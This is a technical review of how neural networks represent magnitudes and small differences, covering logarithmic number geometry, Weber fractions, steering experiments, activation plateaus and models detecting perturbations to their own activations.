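A researcher who measures thresholds with probes has to train a new probe for every stimulus dimension. A possible shortcut is to record a network's vectors for a range of stimuli and predict the thresholds from the distances between those vectors. The pattern of distances is called the *geometry* of the representation. Most tests of this idea use numbers, because language models process them often and psychologists know a lot about how people compare them.

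### From logarithmic spacing to Weber's law

Suppose a network arranges numbers along a line in activation space, with the number S at position a·ln S. The numbers 10 and 20 are then as far apart as 100 and 200, because only the ratio matters. If every position has Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ, the best readout distinguishes S from S + ΔS with

d′ = (a/σ) · ln(1 + ΔS/S)

d′ reaches 0.95, the value for 75% correct in a two-choice task, at the same ΔS/S for every S, so the threshold follows Weber's law. If σ/a is 0.19, the Weber fraction is 0.20.

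The noise matters as much as the spacing, as four invented networks illustrate:

| Spacing | Noise | Threshold at 10 | Threshold at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Equal everywhere | 2 | 20 |
| Logarithmic | Ten times smaller at 100 | 2 | about 2 |
| Even | Equal everywhere | 2 | 2 |
| Even | Ten times larger at 100 | 2 | about 20 |

Researchers need to measure both distances and thresholds to tell these networks apart, because the first two have the same distances and the first and last have the same thresholds.

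*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) gives a more extreme case. It represents each number 10m + r, where r is the last digit, by the single value Ar + Bm. With A = 1, the averages for successive last digits are 1 apart whatever the value of B. If B is 0.005, the numbers from 0 to 999 that share a last digit spread over less than half a unit, so a decoder can read the last digit perfectly. If B is 1, then 18, 27, 36 and 45 all get the value 9, and the best possible decoder gets the last digit right for only 109 of the 1,000 numbers, compared with 100 by guessing.

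Fu, Zhou and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They trained a transformer, an LSTM and a more recent recurrent model called Gated DeltaNet on the same text, each with about 300 million parameters. The vectors for numbers varied with the last digit in all three, and more in the LSTM than in the transformer. But on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, linear probes for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer, 78 on Gated DeltaNet and about 0 on the LSTM. In the LSTM, the vectors for numbers with the same last digit differed so much from one another that the probe could not tell the digits apart.

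Even complete knowledge of the spacing and the noise gives only the best readout's threshold, which the network itself may not reach.

### Cacioli's experiment

Cacioli tested whether the spacing of a model's representations predicts its choices, and registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli later added Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an exploratory third model.

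To measure the geometry, Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, written in digits, into five sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity". Averaging the vector at the number's last token over the five sentences gave one vector per number, and so 325 pairwise distances. Cacioli used *representational similarity analysis* to compare these distances with two sets of predictions, one based on the difference between two numbers and the other on the difference between their logarithms. The comparison used a rank correlation, which depends only on the size order of the distances. Since the 325 distances come from only 26 vectors, Cacioli judged significance by shuffling the numbers' labels thousands of times. The same analysis covered 19 durations, from one second to one year, and 14 physical distances, from one metre to 1,000 kilometres.

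The registered analysis covered the 16 layers in the second half of each model. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing at each of these layers, in both models and for all three kinds of magnitude. At the best-fitting layers for numbers in Llama, the rank correlation was 0.93–0.96 with logarithmic spacing and 0.51–0.69 with even spacing. For durations, a power law fitted slightly better than a logarithm at 9 of Llama's 16 layers.

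The main behavioural task was to compare expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". It used 1,500 pairs covering five reference sizes and six ratios from 1.05 to 3, with the temperature set to zero.

| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number expressions, % correct | 78.5 | 74.8 | 83.9 |
| Weber fraction | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Numbers in digits, % correct | 99.9 | 50.0 | 99.9 |
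| Durations, % correct | 47.9 | 47.1 | not tested |
| Distances, % correct | 49.7 | 50.0 | not tested |

The ratio between the two quantities predicted Llama's and Qwen's accuracy better than the absolute difference did, as Weber's law requires. For Mistral, the absolute difference was the better predictor. Cacioli notes that Llama's and Qwen's Weber fractions fall within the human range for numbers, 0.10 to 0.25, but this is weak evidence of similarity to people because the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and from 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen.

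Cacioli attributes Mistral's 50% score on digits to a faulty readout, since the model's geometry resembled Llama's. But both models compared digits with at least 97.6% accuracy when given the prompts from another part of the same study. In a later experiment in Cacioli's *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), the same version of Mistral scored at least 99.9%. The 50% score therefore probably reflects the prompt more than the model's ability to compare numbers.

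### Does one Weber fraction describe Llama's answers?

An observer with a Weber fraction of 0.20 and uniform noise should be nearly at chance for a ratio of 1.05 and almost perfect for a ratio of 3. Llama did much better than this observer would on the hardest pairs and worse on the easiest.

| | Ratio 1.05 | Ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weber observer, fraction 0.20 | 57% | nearly 100% |
| Llama | 75.2% | 89.2% |

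With 250 pairs at each ratio, sampling error cannot explain a gap of 18 percentage points. On the logarithmic scale, a ratio of 3 is 22.5 times as large a difference as a ratio of 1.05, so d′ should also be 22.5 times as large. Llama's scores convert to d′ values of about 0.96 at 1.05 and 1.75 at 3, which differ by a factor of only 1.8. The score at 1.05 alone implies a Weber fraction of about 5%, while the score at 3 alone implies about 82%. The reported value of 20% fits neither score.

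Occasional random errors could explain why Llama missed 11% of the easiest pairs, but they would make its score on the hardest pairs even more surprising. A better explanation may be that Llama often converts both expressions into exact numbers. A model that converted half the pairs correctly and guessed on the rest would score 75% at every ratio. If some conversions were slightly off, accuracy would rise with the ratio, because a small error is less likely to change which number is larger when the two are further apart. Llama's accuracy would then depend more on how well it interprets phrases like "three dozen" than on the spacing of its number representations.

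The geometry and the Weber fraction also come from different stimuli. Cacioli measured distances between numbers written as digits. Llama made almost no mistakes on digits, although logarithmic spacing with uniform noise would predict many errors for close numbers. The Weber fraction comes from verbal expressions, whose geometry Cacioli did not measure. The registered plan included an analysis of numbers written as words, which might have partly addressed this mismatch, but Cacioli postponed it.

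### Durations, distances and their units

Cacioli concludes that geometry does not guarantee competence, because the models performed at chance on durations and distances. The data support this conclusion, but they don't show that the models cannot compare magnitudes, because the stimuli used mixed units. To compare "1 year" with "200 days", a model has to convert one into the unit of the other.

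Cacioli found that the representations do not abstract away from units. Vectors for the same duration in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less similar than vectors for different durations in the same unit. Under the registered plan, this result required a second version of the experiment with every duration in seconds and every distance in metres. Cacioli did not run it, reasoning that the models had already performed at chance. But they had been tested in the mixed-unit format, so their performance doesn't show what would happen with a single unit. A single-unit version would also be flawed, since a model could ignore the word "seconds" and compare the digits.

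The logarithmic pattern in the geometry of durations may come partly from the unit words. People usually give short durations in seconds and long ones in days or years, so a model that represented only the unit would already place short and long durations far apart.

### Steering at early and late layers

To find out which layers the models use to compare numbers, Cacioli trained a linear probe to predict the logarithm of a number, then steered the activations along the probe's direction during 200 comparisons, with ten random directions as controls. At layer 5 of Llama, steering along the probe's direction changed the probability of the answer by an average of 0.028, which was 4.1 times the effect of a random direction. The ratio was only 1.2 at layer 23, where the geometry was closest to logarithmic.

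Cacioli reports the average change at layer 23 as 0.001 in the table but 0.011 in the text, compared with 0.009 for random directions. The text's figures agree with the reported ratio of 1.2. If they are correct, the effect at layer 23 was about 40% as large as at layer 5 but hardly specific to the chosen direction. If the table is correct, the effect was only 4% as large. In Mistral, the ratios at an early and a late layer were closer together, at 2.9 and 2.3.

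The direction is uncertain because the probe had 4,096 weights to fit 26 numbers. It fitted them perfectly at every layer, but countless other directions would have too. Cacioli confirmed that the main direction of variation among the vectors followed the logarithm of the number, with a correlation above 0.80. However, the later layers may read magnitude along another direction or non-linearly.

Information also moves between token positions. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) reports an experiment that replaced activations in Mistral-7B while it solved addition problems. Before layer 14, replacing the vectors at a number's own tokens changed the answer greatly, while replacing the last token's vector had little effect. After layer 20, the opposite was true. Cacioli's probe used vectors from the numbers' own positions. By layer 23, the relevant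 information in Llama may already have moved to the position where the model answers, so the number's vector could keep its orderly geometry without affecting the choice.

Zhu and colleagues found that a probe could read a number from the vectors of the words after it, but that changing those vectors had almost no effect on the sum. Cacioli cites them as independent support for the idea that late layers store numbers without using them, but their remark about numbers being memorised and not used is about token positions, not layers.

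### Rival accounts of number encoding

Cacioli presents the experiment as a way to settle a dispute over whether language models space numbers logarithmically, evenly, or by their digits. The evidence for even spacing is weaker than it appears. "Linearly" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper means that a weighted sum of activations can recover a number's value. Their probes predicted each number's base-2 logarithm in every experiment, because the numbers ranged from 2 to 10 digits. The probes in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) have the same target. Recovering a number's logarithm this way does not show that the models space 10, 20 and 30 evenly. The probes were also imprecise, with fewer than half of their predictions within 1% of the true number.

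The main evidence for logarithmic spacing from another group depends on the method of analysis. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) took clusters of numbers close to successive powers of ten and measured how the gaps between the clusters changed along a single direction. The spacing is even if each gap is ten times the previous one, and logarithmic if the gaps are equal. They chose the direction both with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, and with partial least squares (PLS), which finds one that varies with the numbers' values.

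With PCA, each gap was between 0.54 and 1.33 times the previous one across six models, which is close to logarithmic or even more compressed. However, PCA barely put the numbers in order in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the rank correlation was 0.41. With PLS, the factor ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. Mistral-7B's spacing looked logarithmic with PCA, at a factor of 1.05, but roughly even with PLS, at 14.87 (standard deviation 8.28). One representation can contain both directions, and behaviour depends on the spacing along the direction that later layers use.

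AlQuabeh and colleagues also tested random strings of letters of the same lengths as the numbers. In Mistral, the strings fell into order almost as well as the numbers, with rank correlations of 0.89 for the strings and 0.96 for the numbers. In LLaMA-2-7B, the correlations were 0.45 for the strings and 0.97 for the numbers. Length alone may therefore account for much of the order in some models but not in others.

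A third account is that models encode each digit separately. Cacioli cites work by Levy and Geva, who found that the ten possible values of a digit form a circle in activation space, with 9 next to 0. An experiment by Zhu and colleagues also supports this account. Mistral-7B correctly answered 6912 when asked for 5678 + 1234. When the researchers replaced the activation at the digit 6 with one from a 9, the model answered 7212, which is 300 more.

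Fu, Zhou and colleagues found that the vectors for numbers contain sinusoidal components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. These components appeared in every language model they examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. On a component with a period of 10, the number 7 is closer to 17 than to 12.

Cacioli tries to reconcile the first two accounts by pointing out that a logarithmic curve is almost straight over a short range. Between 100 and 110, the logarithm departs from a straight line by only about 1% of its total rise, so a linear probe can work well locally even if the overall spacing is logarithmic. AlQuabeh and colleagues make the same point. It is correct, but it does not explain the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose numbers covered many orders of magnitude. Their choice of target resolves the conflict more simply.

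Cacioli's evidence against the digit-based accounts is limited. The number of digits explained 8–15% of the variation in distances, and logarithmic magnitude explained 55–63%, but this comparison doesn't test whether the representation encodes which digits a number contains. The registered plan was to search for repeating components only if the logarithmic and power-law models fitted badly, and they fitted well. The test numbers would have hidden much of any repeating pattern anyway, because all those above 10 except 15 ended in zero.

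A model could have both a logarithmic code for a number's approximate size and a digit-based code for its exact value. A readout that uses the digits can distinguish 847 from 848 as easily as 7 from 8. This would explain how Llama can represent numbers on a logarithmic scale and still compare them almost perfectly when they are written as digits.

### Why might training produce logarithmic spacing?

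*Efficient coding*, a theory from neuroscience, offers a reason. A sensory system with a limited range of responses conveys the most information if it gives common stimuli a larger share of that range. In the simplest version, with uniform noise, the slope of the response at each stimulus value is proportional to how often that value occurs. If a value S occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/S, the slope is also proportional to 1/S, so the response is logarithmic. The threshold is inversely proportional to the slope, so it grows in proportion to S, which is Weber's law.

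Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in a collection of web text. The frequency of a number S fell as 1/S^0.77, somewhat more slowly than 1/S. The simplest version of the theory predicts a response proportional to S^0.23 and a Weber fraction that shrinks as numbers grow. A Weber fraction of 20% at 10, for example, would fall to about 7% at 1,000. The measured geometry was more compressed than predicted, with a best-fitting exponent of about 0.01. Cacioli considers the observed frequencies close enough to 1/S for an approximately logarithmic code, and suggests that competition for space in the model's vectors may add to the compression.

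The evidence is correlational, as Cacioli acknowledges. A stronger test would be to train models on texts with different number frequencies and check whether the spacing changes to match. In a related experiment on last digits, Fu, Zhou and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping the overall frequencies the same. The repeating components remained, but probes could no longer read the last digit from the vectors. Frequencies alone were therefore enough to shape the average spacing of the numbers but not to make the last digit decodable.

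### Category boundaries

Learning to sort stimuli into categories can also change the spacing. People often find it easier to tell apart two speech sounds on opposite sides of a boundary, such as the one between "b" and "p", than two sounds on the same side that differ by the same physical amount. Psychologists call this *categorical perception*.

*Category learning in deep neural networks* derives a similar effect from the goal of classification. Let J(x) be the Fisher information of the representation at stimulus x, and let J_cat(x) measure how quickly the probabilities of the categories change there. For a network with many units and little noise, noise in the representation reduces the information about the category by approximately

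½ × average of J_cat(x)/J(x)

To keep this loss small with a limited total J, the network should make J large wherever J_cat is large. With two categories, and P the probability of one of them,

J_cat = (P′)²/(P(1 − P))

where P′ is the slope of P. For example, suppose a network learns to label lines as "shallow" or "steep", and the probability of "steep" follows a logistic curve (a smooth S-shape) as the tilt increases. J_cat is then 5.3 times as large at the boundary, where P is 0.5, as at the tilt where P is 0.95. If J matches J_cat, the best readout's threshold will be 2.3 times finer at the boundary, because thresholds are proportional to 1/√J.

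If one category is more variable than the other, the peak lies slightly on that category's side of the boundary. Under the theory, a network could improve discrimination near the boundary by spreading the vectors out, by having less noise there, or by having noise in less harmful directions. A researcher who measured only distances would miss the last two kinds of improvement.

In *Categorical Perception*, Cacioli looked for such an effect in six models from five families, at 10 and 100, where numbers gain a digit. The study compared purely logarithmic distances with logarithmic distances plus a fixed bonus for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary. The bonus improved the fit for every model at every layer in the registered range. It raised the rank correlation by 0.02 to 0.09 at 10 and by 0.16 to 0.48 at 100. The vectors for 9 and 10 were 1.4 to 2.3 times as far apart as those for neighbouring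 numbers elsewhere.

The controls mostly gave the expected results. A bonus at 15 made the fit worse, and one at 150 improved it by at most 0.04. A bonus at about 22 °C, taken as the boundary between cold and hot, also made the fit worse. When invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket" replaced the numbers, a bonus at the corresponding position had a small effect if the prompt stated the words' order and almost none otherwise. Cacioli concludes that the written form of the numbers produces most of the effect. The number of tokens cannot fully explain the effect, because Llama's tokeniser encodes 9 and 10 as one token each.

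The leading digit is another possible cause. The numbers from 10 to 19 all begin with 1, as do those from 100 to 199, and this may make their vectors similar. Both numerical controls fell inside these ranges. A control at 30, where the leading digit changes but the number of digits does not, would help separate the two explanations.

The experiment also could not show whether the models discriminate better at the boundary. Four models made almost no errors when choosing the larger number and the other two performed at chance, so Cacioli could not calculate a useful d′ and instead compared the gap between the scores for the two answers. In five of the six models, this gap was larger for pairs on opposite sides of 10, for example 8.39 against 7.77 in Llama. But a gap in scores measures sensitivity only if it is divided by its variability. The difference was also absent for the closest pairs,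 where a threshold would normally lie.

This is also not a direct test of the theory, which applies to categories that a network learns to distinguish and to stimuli whose category is uncertain. Here the category is clear, since 9 has one digit and 10 has two. Only Gemma and Qwen placed the boundary at or near 10 when asked to label the numbers, but the geometry changed there in all six models.

### What an independent replication would need

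Cacioli's two studies overlap in their models and methods, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. The second study repeated the steering experiment only in Llama, with a direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. The effect again fell sharply with depth, from 0.62 at layer 5 to 0.02 at layer 16. But the effects at layers 16 and 23 were still 11 to 34 times those of random directions, whereas in the first study the late-layer direction had barely more effect than a random one.

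AlQuabeh and colleagues provide independent evidence of compression, though their results vary considerably between models and methods. Like Zhu and colleagues, and Fu, Zhou and colleagues, they did not measure a Weber fraction from a model's choices, so the evidence linking the spacing of magnitudes to the threshold for comparing them still comes mainly from Cacioli's data.

Lines would avoid the complications of digits and units. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) provides software that generates pictures for testing Weber's law with line length. A researcher could show a vision-language model many pictures of lines close to 1 cm or 2 cm long, varying their position and thickness. She would need to keep the vector for every picture, instead of averaging them, to estimate the noise as well as the spacing. If the spacing were logarithmic and the noise equal at both lengths,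 the best readout's threshold would be twice as large at 2 cm as at 1 cm. If the noise were also twice as large at 2 cm, the threshold there would be about four times as large. She could then use the model's own choices on the same pictures to test whether its behavioural threshold changes by the predicted factor.

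## Why do some internal differences never change the output?

A layer's geometry or a probe may show that the layer clearly separates two inputs, yet the network may still give both the same answer. This can happen in three ways. Later layers may be insensitive to the direction in which the two representations differ. They may shrink the difference to almost nothing. Or the difference may reach the output and change the probabilities of the possible answers, but not enough to change which is most likely.

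### From an internal difference to the same answer

Changing the activations in a direction perpendicular to a linear readout's weights does not change its output. With the weights (3, 4) from the two-unit example, adding (4, −3) to the activations changes the score by 3×4 − 4×3 = 0, and so does adding (4000, −3000). Image classifiers also have many directions in which activations can change without affecting the output. For a picture of standard size, the last feature map of ResNet-18 has 512 activations at each of 49 positions, or 25,088 in total. The network averages each activation over the positions before it scores the categories, so the scores depend on only 512 averages. Raising an activation at one position and lowering it equally at another therefore cannot change the scores. Two real pictures will rarely differ only in such directions, but much of the difference between them may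 lie there.

How much later layers damp a difference depends on its size. Suppose a block of layers turns a deviation of x from a typical activation into x³. Two such blocks shrink a deviation of 0.1 to 0.000000001 but enlarge a deviation of 2 to 512. A researcher who measured only the Jacobian at the typical activation would find a slope of zero and wrongly conclude that the direction has no effect on later layers. Since language models are almost always injective, a damped difference usually survives, but it can easily be smaller than rounding error or the ordinary variation among inputs.

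The last case depends on how the model chooses a word. Suppose "A" and "B" are the only plausible answers, and the score, or logit, for "A" is higher by 1.0 for one picture and by 0.8 for another. The probabilities of "A" are then

1 / (1 + e^(−1.0)) = 73% and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 69%

Under *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable word, the answer is "A" both times. A researcher who sampled answers at a temperature of 1 would need about 1,000 per picture before the difference of four percentage points reached two standard errors, whereas reading the logits takes one run per picture. The same difference of 0.2 changes the greedy answer if the logit gap crosses zero. For example, gaps of 0.1 and −0.1 give "A" and "B". A very small difference near zero can therefore change the greedy answer when a larger one far from zero does not.

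In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese, using the most effective strength for each token. Non-Chinese tokens kept 9.4% of the probability on average, but they were the model's top choice in only 4.4% of cases.

A researcher can tell the three cases apart by reading the output probabilities and then enlarging the internal difference. If the probabilities shift before it is enlarged, the output stays the same because greedy decoding still picks the same tokens. If they shift only when the difference is much larger, later layers are damping it. If they do not shift at any size, later layers do not use that direction.

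### Stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* (2024) described this kind of damping in GPT-2. It used the term *activation plateaus* for regions where small perturbations hardly change later layers or the output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) then mapped such regions in two newer model families, OLMo and Qwen2.

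They took two prompts and recorded the last token's vector after the first layer for each, A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt, but replaced this vector with the blend

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. For each blend, they measured how far the final layer's vector moved from its original position. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". The model's top predictions for the next word were "quiet" and "a". In Qwen2-0.5B, the final vector hardly moved at first, then jumped near the middle and hardly moved again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches *stable regions* and the jump a boundary between them.

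Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, the median curve had a sharper jump in larger models. It was close to a straight line in models with random weights and steepened during training, though it stopped steepening earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Hundreds or thousands of gates (units that control how much of another signal passes) changed sign within a single blend from one prompt to another, but the output usually jumped only once, so most of these sign changes had little visible effect.

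Similar prompts gave a different pattern. When the sentences ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance grew almost in a straight line, which Janiak and colleagues interpret as a sign that both vectors lie in one region. However, they divided each curve by its own final value, so a straight line doesn't show whether the two outputs were almost identical or clearly different. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

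They report similar regions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B using a different kind of perturbation, so the exception may depend on the method or the model version.

### A threshold inside the network

One explanation of plateaus is that the network suppresses false signals between the features it represents, such as the language or sentiment of a text. Many researchers believe that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature produces weak false signals along others. A network that computes with these features has to suppress the false signals and keep the real ones. It should therefore respond more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture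 of features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction.

They took the last token's vector a after layer 2 and rotated it towards a chosen direction:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d

α is the angle, ‖a‖ is the length of a, and d is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to a. Rotation doesn't change the vector's length, so any effect comes from its new direction. They then measured how far the vector in the second-to-last layer moved, and took the median over 30 short prompts. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest angle at which this distance exceeds a set level.

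This angle resembles a JND because it is the size of difference at which a response reaches a criterion. But the response is a distance rather than a proportion of correct answers, and the measurement involves no noise. The angle also depends on the chosen level, just as a JND depends on whether the experimenter uses 75% or 82% correct. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set the level separately for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of their maximum responses. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) had used a fixed distance of 20.

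The main candidates for features were *contrastive directions*. To find one for gender, for example, the researchers averaged the differences between the vectors for matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 such directions, covering concepts, natural languages and programming languages. For each pair of directions, they measured the plateau-breaking angles α₁ and α₂ of the pure directions and the angle α of various mixtures. They fitted the results with a curve called a superellipse:

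(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

The angle φ sets the proportions of the mixture. If the exponent p is 2, the curve is an ellipse, and the pure directions have no special status. If p is greater than 2, the curve bulges outwards, so a mixture needs a larger change to break the plateau. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure change. The last column of the table gives this factor for the median exponents for Gemma-2-9B.

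| Type of direction | Median p | Extra size needed by an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between randomly paired prompts | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | −0.5% |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to describe each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The strictest control uses the differences in activations between randomly paired prompts, because these directions come from real activations but have no shared meaning.

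The preference for pure directions is small but consistent. Contrastive directions had a mean exponent between 2.24 and 2.63 in every variation of the experiment, including tests on five other models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. When the researchers gradually turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. The evidence is weaker for the directions chosen for their large effect, whose mean exponent had a 95% confidence interval of 2.01 to 2.42.

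The contrastive directions may only approximate the model's real features, which would lower the exponent p. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions but 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The toy network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so it is better evidence for the method than for any particular value of p.

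A high exponent doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also point out that plateaus might be unrelated to superposition. For example, real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and later layers may move slightly displaced activations back to it.

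### Why one number cannot describe a layer

The exponent compares mixtures with pure directions after correcting for how sensitive the network is to each pure direction. These sensitivities differ far more. When the researchers measured response by the change in output probabilities, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as responsive as the least. They had first tried a single response level for all directions, but the least responsive directions never reached it, and the most responsive crossed it at very small angles.

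Researchers can infer little about one kind of stimulus from a JND measured with another. Tilting a line by 2° and making it slightly thicker could move a layer's vector by the same distance. If later layers are much more sensitive to the first movement than to the second, the behavioural threshold for tilt will correspond to a much smaller movement than the threshold for thickness. A single resolution figure for layer 10 would hide this difference. Researchers should state the stimulus dimension and the reference value along with the layer and position.

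The metric tensors that Zhou and colleagues compute for vision models allow sensitivity to differ by direction. They correspond to p = 2, so a tensor that matched the thresholds of two equally sensitive contrastive directions would underestimate the threshold for an even mixture of the two by 4 to 5%. This error is small compared with the differences between directions.

Plateaus could also affect the shape of a psychometric function. In the invented tilt data, d′ roughly doubled whenever the tilt difference doubled. If later layers damp small differences more than large ones and the noise stays the same, doubling the tilt difference should more than double d′. An experimenter could look for this pattern in a model's answers without access to its activations.

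### Do artificial perturbations resemble real differences?

Most evidence for plateaus comes from vectors that no prompt produced. For example, the average of two activations may not correspond to any text. If the network processes such vectors differently from real activations, thresholds measured with them may not apply to real inputs.

Finlayson and colleagues compared real activations from three models with synthetic vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same averages and covariances. As the vectors passed through a layer, real ones typically grew slightly longer, while synthetic ones grew less or shrank. At the layer where growth best separated the two kinds, a real vector grew more than a synthetic one in 96.5% of comparisons for Qwen 3 8B, 98.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 99.7% for OLMo 3 7B. After several more layers, the synthetic vectors began to grow like real ones, which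 Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction.

They also followed circular paths that passed through two activations. The path between two real activations usually crossed a zone where small changes had large effects later in the network, while the path between two synthetic ones usually did not. Results from random noise with realistic averages and covariances can therefore be misleading about how well a network separates real inputs.

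The regions around real activations do affect the output. When Finlayson and colleagues moved the vector for a single token of Llama 3 8B Instruct's reply from a region associated with compliance to one associated with refusal, the model refused to explain why the sky is blue. In the experiment with Chinese, they looked beyond each vector's starting region and chose the push strength, up to a maximum, that moved the vector to where small changes had the least effect on later layers. On text unlike that used for tuning, the top choice was Chinese for 77.9% of tokens, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that the regions are more than a by-product of the measurement.

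These experiments mostly compare unrelated activations. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complex pattern for very similar ones, such as those for the same word in slightly different contexts, and a JND concerns such small differences. A researcher could test this directly by recording the vectors for lines that differ only in tilt, at 20°, 21° and 22°, then replacing the 21° vectors with the average of the other two. If the answer probabilities stayed the same, blending would be a fair substitute for real changes in tilt, at least over this range.

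### A JND defined by task performance

Engineers have used the term "just-noticeable difference" (JND) for a network's tolerance to distortion. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied it to distorted images in *Just Noticeable Difference for Deep Machine Vision*. In *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to activations and defined the JND as the largest distortion that leaves task performance within a small tolerance.

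They froze a vision network and trained a second, small network to predict a harmless distortion δ for each set of activations. Training minimised

λD − ‖δ‖

where D measures how much the distortion changes the task's output and ‖δ‖ is the size of the distortion. The small network therefore learned to make δ as large as possible while changing the output as little as possible. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on image classification, on locating objects and on tracing their outlines. In all three tasks, the predicted distortions reduced performance less than random noise of the same size. When they multiplied the distortions by a factor, performance stayed stable for most models up to a factor of 1 and then dropped noticeably.

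The result confirms that a network can tolerate large changes in some directions but not in others. It is also useful for compression, since rounding more coarsely where the predicted tolerance was high worked better than assigning the same step sizes to random positions.

The boundary at 1 depends on the weight λ, so it is not a fixed property of the activations. Zhao and colleagues set λ to 50 for classification and 200 for the other tasks to bring the two terms to a similar scale. A larger value would favour smaller distortions. In classifiers like ResNet-18, harmless distortions can in principle be arbitrarily large, because changes that cancel out in the average never affect the scores. Zhao and colleagues kept every value of δ between −10 and 10.

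A task-defined JND also differs from discriminative resolution. Suppose a network only has to label lines as "shallow" or "steep". A distortion that erased the difference between lines at 20° and 22° would not change either label if both lines were clearly shallow, even if a probe on the undistorted activations had a threshold of 0.41°. The tolerance would be large because the task doesn't require that detail, whether or not the representation contains it.

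### Can models report changes to their own activations?

A researcher can also perturb a model's activations and ask the model about the change. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed four language models two sentences and perturbed the activations for one sentence at every layer, either by adding Gaussian noise or by switching off randomly chosen activations (dropout). They then asked each model which sentence they had perturbed and took its most likely next word as the answer.

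This is a two-alternative forced-choice task with perturbation strength as the stimulus. All four models reached at least about 80% accuracy, and both Qwen3 models reached 100%. The table shows the lowest dropout rate that moved accuracy away from 50%, and the rate at which accuracy on easy questions about the sentences fell below 95%.

| Model | Lowest detectable dropout rate | Rate that impairs comprehension |
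|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 0.58 |

These lowest rates aren't the usual thresholds, which correspond to 75% correct. Greedy decoding can also hide a difference, as it did with Olmo. At low strengths, Olmo's top answer was often "neither", which put its accuracy below chance. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore compared its logits for "A" and "B" to find the lowest detectable rate.

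The easy questions also served as a control for the possibility that a perturbation biases the model towards the affected sentence, whatever the question. A model that always chose that sentence would get half of the easy questions right, but accuracy stayed above 95% over a range of detectable strengths. This rules out a strong bias but not a weak one. Suppose the perturbation adds 1.0 to the logit for the affected sentence. If the model otherwise has no preference, it will choose that sentence every time and appear to detect the perturbation perfectly. On an easy question, where the correct answer's logit might be 5.0 higher, the same bias would never change the choice. A better control would use a question that cannot be answered from the sentences, such as which of them a neighbour wrote.

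Naming the perturbation was harder. With no examples, only Qwen3-32B showed a consistent ability to do so, and it was strongly biased towards the word "dropout". From the weakest to the strongest perturbations, its accuracy rose from 96.2% to 99.2% for dropout and from 4.3% to 15.5% for noise. If all its answers were either "dropout" or "noise", its d′ rose from about 0.06 to 1.4. An unbiased observer with a d′ of 1.4 would be right about 76% of the time, but Qwen3-32B averaged only 57% on the strongest perturbations. With the labels "masking" and "jitter", the bias largely disappeared, and the model identified noise in up to 89.6% of cases. Unrelated labels, such as "rotation" and "permutation", did not produce the same pattern.

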